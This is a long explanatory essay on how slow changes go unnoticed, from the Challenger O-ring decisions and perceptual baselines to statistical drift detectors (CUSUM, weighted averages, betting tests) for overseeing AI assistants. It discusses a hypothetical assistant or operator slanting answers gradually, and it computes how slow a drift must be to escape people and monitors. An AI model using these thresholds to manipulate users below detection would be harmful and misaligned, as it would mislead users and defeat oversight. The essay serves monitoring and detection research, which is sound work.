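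Engineers first found gas damage to a space shuttle O-ring after a flight in 1981. The design did not allow for such damage, but they analysed it and concluded that the ring still had a margin of safety, so the shuttle kept flying. When later flights brought back more damage, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted and gradually widened the range they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. By an outsider's standard the engineers were taking greater and greater risks, but each decision looked reasonable next to the one before it.

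On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch. They could not show a clear link between cold and damage, partly because the discussion focused on flights with damage, some of which had taken place in warm weather. Their managers overruled them. The link became visible when the commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights, including those without damage. All four launches with joints colder than 18 °C (65 °F) had suffered damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones.

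This case supports the second premise, about the lost starting point, more than the first. The engineers noticed the damage, since they measured it and wrote it down, but their idea of what damage was acceptable changed.

One disaster cannot show how often this happens. Vaughan chose the case because it ended badly, and organisations also accept many small anomalies that never hurt anyone. Some of those decisions are correct, because engineers have learned from experience that a part is stronger than they first thought. But a long run of successes looks much the same whether the part is strong or the organisation has been lucky.

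### Approving an AI agent's actions

The same ambiguity arises when people supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or running programs. A user can approve each action before the agent takes it or let the agent proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it take every action without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%.

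Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking every action in advance to watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something looks wrong. The figures fit that interpretation and count against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention.

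However, the data don't measure whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed. Experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. People whose first sessions went badly may also have stopped using the product, so some of the rise in automatic approval could come from who stayed rather than from individuals changing their habits.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), a survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, hints that people become less careful in office work more generally. The 319 participants described 936 examples of using AI at work. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability. These are correlations in self-reported data, so they don't establish that trust made anyone careless. People may think less about a task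 because it is easy, and trust the AI with it for the same reason.

Checking less can be reasonable. Suppose that reading an action takes a minute and catches every error, and that a missed error takes an hour to repair. If 5% of actions contain an error, reading one saves an average of three minutes of repair, so it is worth the minute. If the agent improves and the error rate falls to 1%, reading saves only 36 seconds, and the user is right to stop. But if an error could destroy data that would take 100 hours to replace, reading remains worthwhile at 1% and even at 0.1%.

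Users are justified in checking an AI agent's work less when its errors have become rarer or easier to fix. Their standards have slipped if they check less without such a reason, or if they still open each action but catch fewer errors of the same kind. Counting approvals can't distinguish justified trust from slipping standards, but an experimenter could do so by planting known errors in the agent's work and measuring how many users catch after a week and after a year.

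Even justified trust can go out of date. Someone who has stopped reviewing an agent's actions notices only the errors that cause visible trouble. If an update raises the error rate again, the user will probably find out from broken code. A faint slant in the agent's research summaries would cause no such trouble, so a user who stopped checking in January for good reasons might still not be checking in December, when those reasons no longer hold.

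### Written rules and new reviewers

An organisation may already use written rules and rotate its reviewers to guard against this drift. A written rule doesn't adapt to what people have recently seen, and a new reviewer hasn't spent months getting used to a slow decline, so both measures probably help, but less than one might hope.

In an experiment with 91 students, Levari and colleagues told some participants to judge each colour the same way throughout, which is close to a rule. They gave others the same instruction and also offered a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. Both groups still called more dots blue as blue dots became rare. NASA had far more elaborate rules, and Vaughan argues that the people who approved the shuttle flights largely followed them. The rules included formal procedures for accepting a known problem, and people used these procedures repeatedly.

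Precise rules resist drift better than vague ones, but mainly in the things they cover. If a rule says "Answers must be balanced", the reviewer has to decide what counts as balanced, and that judgement can drift. A more precise rule might require any answer that says rent control reduces building to also say that it helps tenants keep their homes. This leaves much less to decide, so a reviewer can apply it the same way in January and December. However, an assistant could obey that rule and still put the drawbacks first every time.

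Rotation has a similar limit. New reviewers who learn the standard from their colleagues and the assistant's current answers inherit any earlier drift, much as each new generation of fishers took depleted stocks as normal. Suppose that reviewers' standards slip by one point a month and that a new reviewer takes over every three months. After a year, the standard has slipped 12 points if each reviewer learns from the last, but it never slips by more than three if they all train on the same set of graded answers from January.

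There is some evidence that the effects of such training last, though only for the length of an experiment. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, people who began with feedback kept their standard in a later block without feedback. But that was the cautious standard they had adopted when blue dots were rare, so training can teach people to miss things as well as to judge soundly.

Lyu and colleagues propose mixing a few cases with known answers into an expert's ordinary work and giving immediate feedback on those. This would show supervisors whether a reviewer had become stricter or laxer, but it would also add work. The known answers have to predate the drift. If reviewers first graded the cases after an assistant had been slanted for a year, every new reviewer who trained on them would learn the slanted standard.

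## An estimate of how fast a change can go unnoticed

People who judge the present against the recent past can miss a slow change but should notice a fast one. A simple model gives a rough dividing line between the two, based on the smallest difference people can detect, how much attention they pay, and how quickly their baseline moves. The model and the calculations based on it are illustrations, not results from any study.

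### The gap between present and baseline

Suppose a quantity M grows by a constant proportion g each day. The observer compares it with a baseline B, a weighted average of past values. The value from s days ago has weight proportional to e^(−s/T), so recent days count most. T is the observer's memory length, and about 63% of the weight falls on the last T days.

The quantity s days ago was M × e^(−gs). Averaging over the whole past gives

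B = (1/T) ∫₀^∞ M e^(−gs) e^(−s/T) ds = M / (1 + gT)

The relative gap between the present and the baseline is therefore

(M − B) / B = gT

In effect, the baseline is about T days out of date, and the quantity grows by about gT in that time. If the quantity was steady before it began to grow, the gap starts at zero and reaches about 95% of gT within three memory lengths. It then levels off, although the quantity keeps growing.

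Suppose the observer notices a change when the gap exceeds a × k. Here k is the Weber fraction and a is a multiplier for inattention, equal to 1 for someone watching carefully and higher for anyone else. Growth then goes unnoticed indefinitely, however large the total, if

g < ak / T

For example, with a Weber fraction of 5%, an a of 2 and a memory length of 30 days, the limit is 0.05 × 2 / 30, or about 0.33% a day. At that rate the quantity doubles in about 208 days and more than triples in a year. An equally inattentive observer with a fixed record of the starting value would notice after about 29 days, when the quantity had grown by 10%.

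The limit is fairly sharp. At 0.4% a day, the gap would rise toward 12%, passing 10% after about 50 days. By then the quantity would have grown by 22%.

### Which values have evidence behind them

The table changes one value at a time from the example.

| Values | Fastest unnoticed growth per day | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| k = 5%, a = 2, T = 30 days | 0.33% | 208 days |
| k = 1% | 0.07% | 2.8 years |
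| k = 8% | 0.53% | 130 days |
| a = 1 | 0.17% | 416 days |
| a = 5 | 0.83% | 83 days |
| T = 7 days | 1.4% | 49 days |
| T = 1 year | 0.03% | 6.9 years |

Psychologists have measured k well for simple senses such as brightness and weight, but a is much less certain. Experiments on change blindness don't give a value for it as a multiple of k, because they mostly recorded whether people noticed a particular change, not how large the gap had become when they noticed it.

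Experiments on office lighting are a better guide. *The Effect of Ramps in Temperature and Electric Light Level*, by Newsham, Donnelly and colleagues, reviews an experiment by Shikakura and colleagues in which the light on people's desks rose or fell over periods of up to 16 seconds. People with no task missed changes of up to 8%, while people doing office work missed changes of up to about 20%. That suggests an *a* of about 2.5 for someone who is working. But in another experiment in the review, by Kryszczuk and Boyce, the light fell by about 20% before people noticed, whether or not they were doing subtraction.

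The 30-day memory in the example is a guess. Moore and colleagues found that people's baseline for weather adjusts over about five years. For colour, Frey and Whitney suggest that what people saw roughly 20 seconds ago can shape what they see now. That figure is midway between the lags in two of their couch experiments, about 13 and 27 seconds. Five years is nearly eight million times as long as 20 seconds, so an estimate of T from one setting is of little use in another.

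The couch experiments also leave a basic assumption of the model untested. The lag in people's answers was still growing when the films ended, which Frey and Whitney take as evidence against a fixed lag. The model also predicts that the lag grows at first, but that it levels off after about three memory lengths. The films were too short to show whether it does.

How far the formula applies depends on what is changing.

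| What is changing | Noticeable difference | Memory length | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, warmth and other surroundings | Measured for many senses | Varies from seconds to years | Rough |
| A number on a dashboard | The gap that makes someone act | Often a setting | Calculable if both are known |
| An opinion | No known unit | Recalled view moves with the new one | None |

### Light and warmth

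Daylight changes colour a great deal between dawn and dusk, but people rarely see it happening. Pastilha, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal dynamics of daylight perception*, tested whether the change is too slow to see. They put 22 people in a white room and gradually changed the colour of its lighting for 10 seconds. The smallest change people could detect was about 2 units on a standard scale of colour difference. Daylight changes by at most 0.3 units in that time, but at that rate it would change by 2 units in just over a minute.

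The direction of a change also matters, and the model doesn't account for it. When the room's light was strongly tinted at the start, people noticed it becoming more neutral after a change of about 7.1 units, but noticed it becoming more tinted after only 4.0.

Temperature in degrees Celsius has no true zero, so the model uses amounts instead of percentages. With a memory length of T minutes, a steady change of v degrees a minute produces a gap of v × T degrees. According to *Thermal illusions for thermal displays*, people can detect a rise of 0.3 °C on skin at 34 °C, but miss a rise of 5 or 6 °C if it happens at 0.5 °C a minute. If 0.3 °C is the smallest gap they can feel, missing the slow rise implies a memory length of less than 36 seconds.

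*Material recognition based on thermal cues* gives a similar figure of 4 or 5 °C. It attributes the effect to adaptation, in which the skin gradually stops responding to a constant temperature and so has no fixed reference point. But slow changes go unnoticed only while the skin stays between 30 and 36 °C. Outside that range, the skin presumably keeps feeling hot or cold, so the total unnoticed change cannot grow without limit as it does in the model.

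The lighting experiment by Kryszczuk and Boyce fits the model less well. In its slowest trials, the light took about 24 seconds to fall by 20%. For a 20-second memory, the model predicts that people would notice only after a drop of about 40%, but they noticed at about 20% whatever the speed. They were waiting for a change, so they may have remembered the starting brightness for longer than people who casually look at a couch.

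Room temperature is a clearer counterexample. Newsham and colleagues describe a study by Griffiths and McIntyre in which 32 people, who did not expect a change, rated their comfort every hour. They detected a drift of 0.5 °C an hour, 60 times slower than the drift people fail to notice on their skin. They may have been reacting to how warm the room was rather than to the change.

Newsham and colleagues nevertheless conclude that office workers are unlikely to notice a rise of about 1.5 °C over two or three hours. In their experiment with 62 people, half the group experienced a similar rise along with dimmer lights. Among people sitting away from the windows, those in the changing conditions became more distracted by temperature changes during the afternoon, while those in constant conditions became less so, which suggests that some of the first group had probably noticed something.

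### A number on a dashboard

Anyone who reads a dashboard can tell 100 from 101, so for a displayed number, k is the gap that makes someone stop and look, not a limit of the senses. The memory length is often a setting. Suppose a dashboard raises an alert when today's figure is 10% above the average of the last 30 days, with each day counting equally. That average is about 15 days out of date, so the figure can grow by up to about 0.65% a day, doubling in about 107 days, without ever triggering the alert.

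The choice of comparison period can change how serious an event looks. *Decoding climate anomalies* compares the European heatwave of August 2003 with two baselines. Most decision-makers would consider the heatwave extreme compared with a 30-year average, but probably not compared with the average for 2018 to 2022, which were hot, dry years.

Inflation provides evidence about how people follow a number over many years. Pfäuti (2023), in *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges*, measured attention by how far Americans revise their expectations when inflation differs from what they expected. They revise by 0.18 percentage points for each point of error when inflation is below about 4% a year, and by 0.35 when it is higher. A sudden change in attention fitted the data better than a gradual one.

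This resembles the model because the threshold depends on how fast prices are rising, not on how much they have risen in total. Inflation just under a threshold of 4% a year would double prices in about 18 years. In *Inflation and attention thresholds*, Korenok, Munro and Chen used internet searches and Twitter posts and found such thresholds in most of the 37 countries they studied. *Inflation Thresholds and Inattention* puts the American threshold between 2% and 4%.

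An inflation threshold of 4% a year would fit a memory length of one year and a noticeable gap of 4%, or five years and 20%, so we can't work out either value from the threshold alone. People also still respond to inflation below the threshold, about half as strongly as they do above it.

People can also misremember old prices in a way that makes a change easier to notice. Neuroscience News' *Intermittent Attention and Poor Memory Shape Public Perceptions of Inflation* describes surveys in the United States and Argentina, some of them with shoppers who had just left a supermarket. People tended to remember past prices as much lower than they were, and so overestimated inflation. The model doesn't account for this kind of error, because its baseline can only lag behind the true value.

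### An opinion

The formula gives no speed limit for opinions, partly because opinions have no natural unit in which to measure k or g.

Memory also works differently. In the model, the baseline lags behind the present by a certain time. But people who change their minds tend to recall their old opinion as closer to the new one, even a few minutes after the change. Suppose the recalled opinion moves a fraction c as far as the real one. The gap that the person could notice is then

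(1 − c) × total shift

This contains neither g nor T, so the speed of the change makes no difference. If c is two thirds, roughly as in the experiments on beliefs about spanking, a 30-point shift looks like a 10-point one, whether it took an hour or a year. If c is 1, the person can't notice any shift from memory alone, however large. Those experiments changed beliefs in a single session, so c might be different after a year.

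Going slowly could still help to hide an influence, because a faint slant attracts less suspicion than an open argument. But here the user would be failing to notice the assistant's behaviour rather than her own change of mind. To apply the formula to the assistant's answers, researchers would need to measure how large a difference in slant readers can detect and how long users remember an assistant's usual tone, and without those figures any estimate of how fast a slant could grow unnoticed is a guess.

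### Where the model could be wrong

The model's baseline moves a little every day, but people may update theirs in jumps. In an experiment by Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2017, *Discrete Adjustment to a Changing Environment*), participants left their estimates alone for a while and then changed them by a large or small amount. A baseline that stays fixed between jumps temporarily preserves the starting point, and if it stays fixed for long enough, even slow growth will produce a noticeable gap.

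In *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024), participants saw rings drawn one at a time from a box and estimated the share that were blue, while that share slowly rose and fell. Some adjusted their estimates in jumps and others more continuously, depending partly on how much effort it took to enter a new estimate.

Forsgren and colleagues did not tell the 30 participants in their first experiment that the share could change. The participants' estimates were off by an average of 33 percentage points when the share changed quickly and 25 when it changed slowly. The average error was below 20 points in earlier experiments, where people knew that a change was possible. A person who suspects that an assistant's answers may shift might likewise follow the shift better than the model suggests.

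A sudden event can also prompt people to compare the present with the past. When Frey and Whitney replaced the couch with a boat of the same colour, 53% of people said they had noticed the couch changing colour, compared with 22% when the couch stayed. Frey and Whitney acknowledge that some of them may have meant the change from couch to boat.

Other people and written records can supply a starting point that an observer has lost. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* examined 64 measures on which older and younger people saw their environment differently, and older people had the higher baseline on 55 of them. In the model, someone whose memory is ten times as long can notice growth that is ten times slower, and then tell others.

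People can also notice a gradual change through its consequences. The project behind *Informing the Boiling Frog* began partly because the lake in Princeton, New Jersey, had not frozen for several winters in a row, so nobody could skate on it. One of the researchers, then an undergraduate, traced the decline by talking to long-term residents and searching newspaper archives. People had noticed the loss of skating, though they might never have noticed a slightly warmer winter.

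A change can also prompt people to act because of its consequences, almost regardless of its size or speed. In a study by Tenner and colleagues, which Newsham and colleagues review, 20 people worked while their lights dimmed by 8% every three minutes. They turned the lights back up after a fall of about 60% on average when the maximum was 3,100 lux, but after about 30% when it was 830 lux. If they had been reacting to a fixed percentage change, the two figures would have been the same, so they probably acted when the light became too dim for their work.

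## Statistical methods that detect slow drift

People usually look for slow change by comparing a current impression with a remembered one. A statistical method can combine thousands of measurements and compare them with a fixed starting value, so it can detect a shift much smaller than the ordinary variation between measurements.

The calculations below that have no named source are illustrations. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that errors are independent and follow a normal distribution.

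### Averaging over many people

Random errors partly cancel when someone averages many measurements. If single measurements have a standard deviation of SD, the average of n of them has a standard deviation of

SD / √n

Four times as many measurements therefore halve the error.

To find out whether an AI has shifted opinions, a researcher can compare people who used it with similar people who did not. Both averages contain error, so the number of people needed in each group is about

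n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true shift in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (the study's power). Detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, the figure Kalla found for covert argument, takes about 13,600 people in each group, while detecting a shift ten times as large takes about 136.

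Asking everyone's opinion before the experiment as well as after it reduces the number of people needed, because much of the variation in later answers comes from differences that already existed. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 36% of its former size, or about 4,900 people in each group.

Even with that correlation, Kalla's experiment had only about a one in four chance of detecting a true shift of 0.034, if its three groups were the same size. A company with millions of users could easily reach the larger sample sizes.

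Averaging does not remove errors that the measurements share. Suppose the same person scores 365 of an assistant's answers for slant, and that person's habits give any two scores a correlation of just 0.01. The average of the 365 scores is then only as precise as an average of about 79 independent scores, and scoring more answers would never make it more precise than an average of 100.

### Control charts

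A comparison between two groups produces a result only at the end of a study, but an overseer wants to know soon after something changes. Factories have the same problem with machines that slip out of adjustment, and in the 1920s Walter Shewhart devised a chart to detect it. An inspector plots each measurement and investigates any that falls more than three standard deviations from the normal average.

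Statisticians compare such methods by their average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. If nothing has changed, about 0.27% of measurements fall outside Shewhart's limits by chance, so a false alarm comes about every 370 observations. If the average shifts by one standard deviation, about 2.3% fall outside, and an alarm comes after about 44 observations on average.

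The Shewhart chart is slow to detect small shifts because it judges each measurement separately. Ten measurements in a row could all be slightly high without causing an alarm. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up the small excesses:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

Here x is the distance of the latest measurement from the normal average, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. While nothing has changed, x averages zero and the allowance keeps bringing S back down. If the average of x rises above k, S tends to climb. A second sum detects falls in the same way.

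The allowance is usually half the shift that the inspector wants to detect, because a measurement above the halfway point is more likely to come from the shifted process than from the normal one. The floor at zero keeps the running total from becoming very negative during a long normal period, which would delay detection of a later shift.

A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives an example with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After seven measurements, the average rises to 56.6, an increase of about 1.3 standard deviations. The allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 5. S is 0.141 just before the rise.

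| Observation | x | S |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.952 | 1.593 |
| 9 | 1.892 | 2.985 |
| 10 | 1.860 | 4.346 |
| 11 | 1.136 | 4.982 |
| 12 | 1.431 | 5.913 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the fifth measurement after the change, although no measurement in the series is more than 2.2 standard deviations from the old average.

The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change, which is when S last rose above zero. In this example that date would be six observations too early, because S had been above zero since the second observation.

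The exponentially weighted moving average is another way to use past measurements:

z = λx + (1 − λ) × previous z

If λ is 0.2, the latest measurement has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. The alarm sounds when z moves too far from the normal average. The observer in the earlier model used the same kind of average as a moving baseline, but here the average only smooths recent measurements, and the baseline stays fixed.

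The textbook compares the three methods by average run length, using λ = 0.2 for the weighted average.

| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM and the weighted average detect a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so inspectors often run it alongside a CUSUM.

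The time to a false alarm varies widely around these averages. With one measurement a day and an average of one false alarm every 370 observations, or about one a year, there is a 24% chance of a false alarm in the first 100 days.

The table also assumes that the inspector knows the normal average and standard deviation exactly. In practice, the inspector estimates both from an earlier period, and errors in those estimates can make false alarms much more common than intended. In one of the textbook's examples, which uses 100 earlier measurements, the limits have to be about 15% wider to give 90% confidence that false alarms will be as rare as planned.

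### A slow ramp

In all these examples the average jumps to a new level and stays there. Gradual manipulation would look more like a ramp. Suppose the average rises by 0.01 standard deviations with each observation.

The calculation is easy without noise. With an allowance of 0.5, S stays at zero for the first 50 observations. The next observations add 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, so after m of them

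S = 0.01 × m(m + 1) / 2

S passes 5 when m is 32, so the alarm comes at observation 82. A Shewhart chart would take about 300 observations to raise an alarm, because the average would have to rise by three standard deviations.

Noise in real measurements brings the alarm forward, since a few high values can carry S over the threshold early. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reproduces published results in which the alarm for this ramp comes after about 62 observations on average, with the same allowance and a slightly higher threshold of 5.62. Knoth's *xDshewhartrunsrules.arl* gives 96 for a Shewhart chart, and Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* gives 54 for a weighted average with the same false alarm rate as that chart.

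The next table shows how the same CUSUM performs on faster and slower ramps. The CUSUM detects change in one direction and gives a false alarm about once every 1,730 observations. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Rise per observation (SD) | Average observations until alarm | Total shift by then (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 61.8 | 0.62 |
| 0.001 | 275 | 0.28 |
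| 0.0005 | 412 | 0.21 |

A slower ramp takes longer to detect, but the total drift is smaller when the alarm sounds because the CUSUM has more measurements to compare with the same starting value. People with a moving baseline may never notice a slow enough ramp. Some of the alarms in the last row would occur by chance, though, because 412 observations are enough for an occasional false alarm.

A method designed for gradual drift can do better still. Zou, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes*, compared five methods for detecting it. When false alarms had to be very rare, the best overall was one that tests for a straight-line trend instead of a jump.

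Fitting a straight line also shows how much a known starting point is worth. With n evenly spaced measurements, the standard error of the estimated slope is about

- √3 × SD / n^1.5 if the starting level is known
- √12 × SD / n^1.5 if the measurements must also supply the starting level

The error in the estimated slope is twice as large when the starting level is unknown, so an analyst needs about 59% more measurements to get the same precision.

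### Delay and false alarms

Lowering the threshold detects a change sooner but causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), illustrates this with a series whose average rises by 0.1 standard deviations at observation 500. The rise is invisible in a plot of the data. A CUSUM detects it after 60 more observations, but with a threshold half as high it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112. The delay of 60 was lucky, since a standard approximation puts the average for these settings at roughly 200.

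In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proved a limit on how good this compromise can be. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain the result. Lorden measured delay by its average in the worst case, meaning the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable measurements before it. If false alarms are rare, no method can bring this delay below about

log(γ) / I

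Here γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, log is the natural logarithm, and I measures how much information each observation gives about the change. For a shift of d standard deviations in the average, I is d²/2. Lorden showed that the CUSUM reaches the limit when false alarms are very rare, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is the best method at any false-alarm rate. Both proofs assume a sudden change of known size, so they do not show that the CUSUM is best for a ramp.

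Under the formula, halving the size of a shift roughly quadruples the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a fixed delay of 2.3/I, which is about five observations for a shift of one standard deviation and about 51 for a shift of 0.3 standard deviations.

Suppose an operator adds a slant of 0.3 standard deviations to an assistant's answers about rent control, and an overseer scores one answer a day. If the overseer accepts one false alarm in ten years, the simple formula gives a detection delay of 182 days. This estimate is too long because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and a closer approximation gives about 90 days. If the overseer scores 100 answers a day and charts their average, the slant is three times the standard deviation of that average, and the CUSUM detects it in about two days. Collecting more data is therefore the main way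 to detect small shifts quickly without more false alarms.

### Tests that allow constant checking

A common mistake is to rerun an ordinary statistical test whenever new data arrive. If each run has a 5% risk of a false positive, a false alarm is almost certain after enough runs.

Many companies use one AI model as a judge to score another's answers, and repeatedly test whether the gap between the judge's scores and human scores has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applied a common version of this test, set to a 5% risk of false alarm and using a moving window of recent scores, to streams of data in which nothing changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of them. In streams with a real change, 16 of 60 detections came before the change.

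Some newer tests stay valid however often people check them. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose a fair assistant would put a drawback first in half of its answers about rent control. A monitor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets a fifth of its money each time that the next answer will put a drawback first. Its money grows by 20% if a drawback comes first and shrinks by 20% if a benefit does.

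If the assistant is fair, the expected amount stays at $1 however long the betting continues. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that, by Ville's inequality, the chance of the money ever reaching c times its starting value is then at most 1/c. If an overseer raises an alarm when the money reaches $20, the chance of ever having a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if they check every answer for years.

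If the assistant puts a drawback first 60% of the time, the money typically grows by about 2% per answer and reaches $20 after about 150 answers. One fifth is the ideal stake for a 60% lean. The monitor can also adjust its stake based on past answers, as long as it sets each stake before seeing the next answer.

This guarantee makes detection slower when a change starts late. If the assistant is fair for its first 150 answers, the $1 typically shrinks to about five cents. Once the slant begins, the balance must first recover that loss, so the alarm takes about 300 answers instead of 150. A CUSUM avoids this delay because S cannot fall below zero, but for the same reason it will eventually raise a false alarm.

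In Li's experiments, a betting test detected a real change of judge in all 60 runs. A method closely related to the CUSUM, which Li had set to produce few false alarms, detected a change of this kind only 8% of the time. Li designed the betting test and compared the methods in only one application, so the results don't establish which is better in general.

The same mathematics can estimate the size of a shift. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes confidence sequences, which are ranges that an analyst updates with each new observation. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every point in the study, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at a sample size chosen in advance. An overseer can therefore track the estimated total shift and stop whenever it looks worrying. To allow this, the ranges must be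 wider than ordinary intervals.

### Limiting the speed or the total

A CUSUM's input determines what it can detect. If x is the distance from a fixed starting level, the method limits the total shift, however slowly someone raises the level. Once the shift is well above the allowance, S tends to climb until the alarm sounds.

A steady shift smaller than the allowance does not make S climb on average, so the CUSUM detects it only when noise carries S over the threshold. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, gives an average of 139 observations to detect a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 281 for a Shewhart chart. That is slow, given that the same CUSUM raises a false alarm every 465 observations on average even without a shift. A smaller allowance would help, but it would need a higher threshold to keep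 false alarms equally rare, which would delay detection of larger shifts.

If x is instead the change since the previous measurement, the CUSUM limits speed. Without the floor at zero, the sum after n days would be

S = (latest score − first score) − k × n

The daily changes add up to the total shift, but S also subtracts the allowance k every day. Suppose k is 0.02 standard deviations a day and an assistant's slant grows by 0.01 a day. After a year, the slant has grown by 3.65 standard deviations, but S has had no tendency to rise. Comparing the latest answers with the first ones would make the shift obvious. An overseer who wants to catch both sudden faults and slow drift therefore needs to limit both the speed of change and the total change.

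*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an AI system's users, prompts, sources and model can all change after its release, and that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways to set a control chart's limits. Fixed limits are calculated once from an initial period, while adaptive limits are recalculated from a moving window of recent observations. Adaptive limits suit a system that is supposed to change, because fixed ones would eventually trigger an alarm about every improvement.

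But a method that keeps relearning what is normal has a shifting baseline of its own, and a gradual change can lead it along.

An overseer can use adaptive limits to find sudden faults and also compare the system with its starting point from time to time. Someone still has to judge whether the total change is an improvement.

### Watching many topics

An assistant could be fair about rent control and slanted about vaccines, so an overseer may want a separate chart for each topic. If 100 topics each have a CUSUM chart that gives a false alarm every 465 days, the overseer will get one about every five days.

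Raising the threshold solves this but moderately increases the detection delay. To make false alarms 100 times rarer, the threshold has to rise from 5 to about 9.6, which increases the average delay for a one-SD shift from about 10 observations to about 20. The delay only doubles because it grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Betting tests need a similar correction, and Li multiplies the money required for an alarm by the number of tests, so 100 tests would each have to reach $2,000 instead of $20.

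Combining all the topics into one score would avoid the correction but could hide the change. If 100 topics are equally common and one shifts by a standard deviation, the overall average moves by only 0.01 standard deviations. Li tested this with a decline in quality that affected only one type of question. A single overall test did not detect the decline at any sampling rate Li tried, while separate tests for each type detected it at those same sampling rates.

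### Opposite changes that cancel

An average can also stay the same while many people's views change, because a chatbot like Kalla's or one that flatters its users pushes supporters and opponents in opposite directions. Suppose half of a population supports rent control, with an average rating of 70 out of 100, and the other half opposes it, with an average of 30. The standard deviation within each half is 15.

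| What the chatbot does | Overall average | Overall standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 25.0 |
| Moves everyone 5 points against their own side | 50 | 21.2 |
| Moves everyone 5 points further towards their own side | 50 | 29.2 |

A chart of the average would miss all of these cases, but a chart of the spread would show both kinds of influence. The textbook describes one that scores each measurement by its distance from the normal average, in either direction, and runs a CUSUM on the scores. It takes about 34 observations to detect a 32% rise in the standard deviation, while a Shewhart chart of the same scores takes about 158. A shift in the average also increases these distances, so an overseer needs a chart of the average as well to tell whether the average or the spread has changed.

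Opposite shifts can also leave the spread almost unchanged. Suppose an assistant moves younger users 5 points towards rent control and older users 5 points away from it, and age was unrelated to their original views. The average stays at 50 and the standard deviation rises only from 25 to about 25.5. An experiment would need about 20,000 people with the assistant and 20,000 without it to detect that rise with 80% power. If the researcher analyses the two age groups separately, the shift in each is 0.2 standard deviations, and each group needs only about 390 people with the assistant and 390 without it.

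This only works if the researcher thinks to divide people by age. If the split were between renters and owners, or between people who write long questions and people who write short ones, comparing age groups would not reveal it. Testing every possible division would bring back the problem of false alarms, so it helps to choose the most plausible divisions before looking at the data.

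## What to monitor and what to compare it with

Statistical methods can detect a small drift only if someone has measured the right thing and recorded a baseline. To catch gradual manipulation, a monitoring programme would have to track an assistant's answers, its users' opinions and the language of the wider public. Researchers have already tried most of the necessary methods, usually for other purposes.

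### The same questions for every version

A company can change an AI model without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider alters something around it, such as a safety filter. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. Providers make both kinds of change unilaterally and don't always announce them. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one measured bias in a model's answers halved in seven weeks, although the model's recorded name and version had not changed.

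Detecting a change in a model is cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities they gave to possible first words or word fragments of a reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages. It could detect a single extra training step. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 or more for two existing methods. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 likely changes.

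Only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. But neither method shows whether a change made the model more hostile to rent control or just moved it to different hardware, which requires asking the model about rent control.

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reports how 12 models answered more than 12,000 questions, asked almost every day from July to November 2024. Some questions had answers that should stay the same, such as how a candidate had voted before 2024. Others had answers that campaign news could change. If a model's answers to the first kind change, the model itself has probably changed, whereas changes in its answers to the second kind may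 reflect the news.

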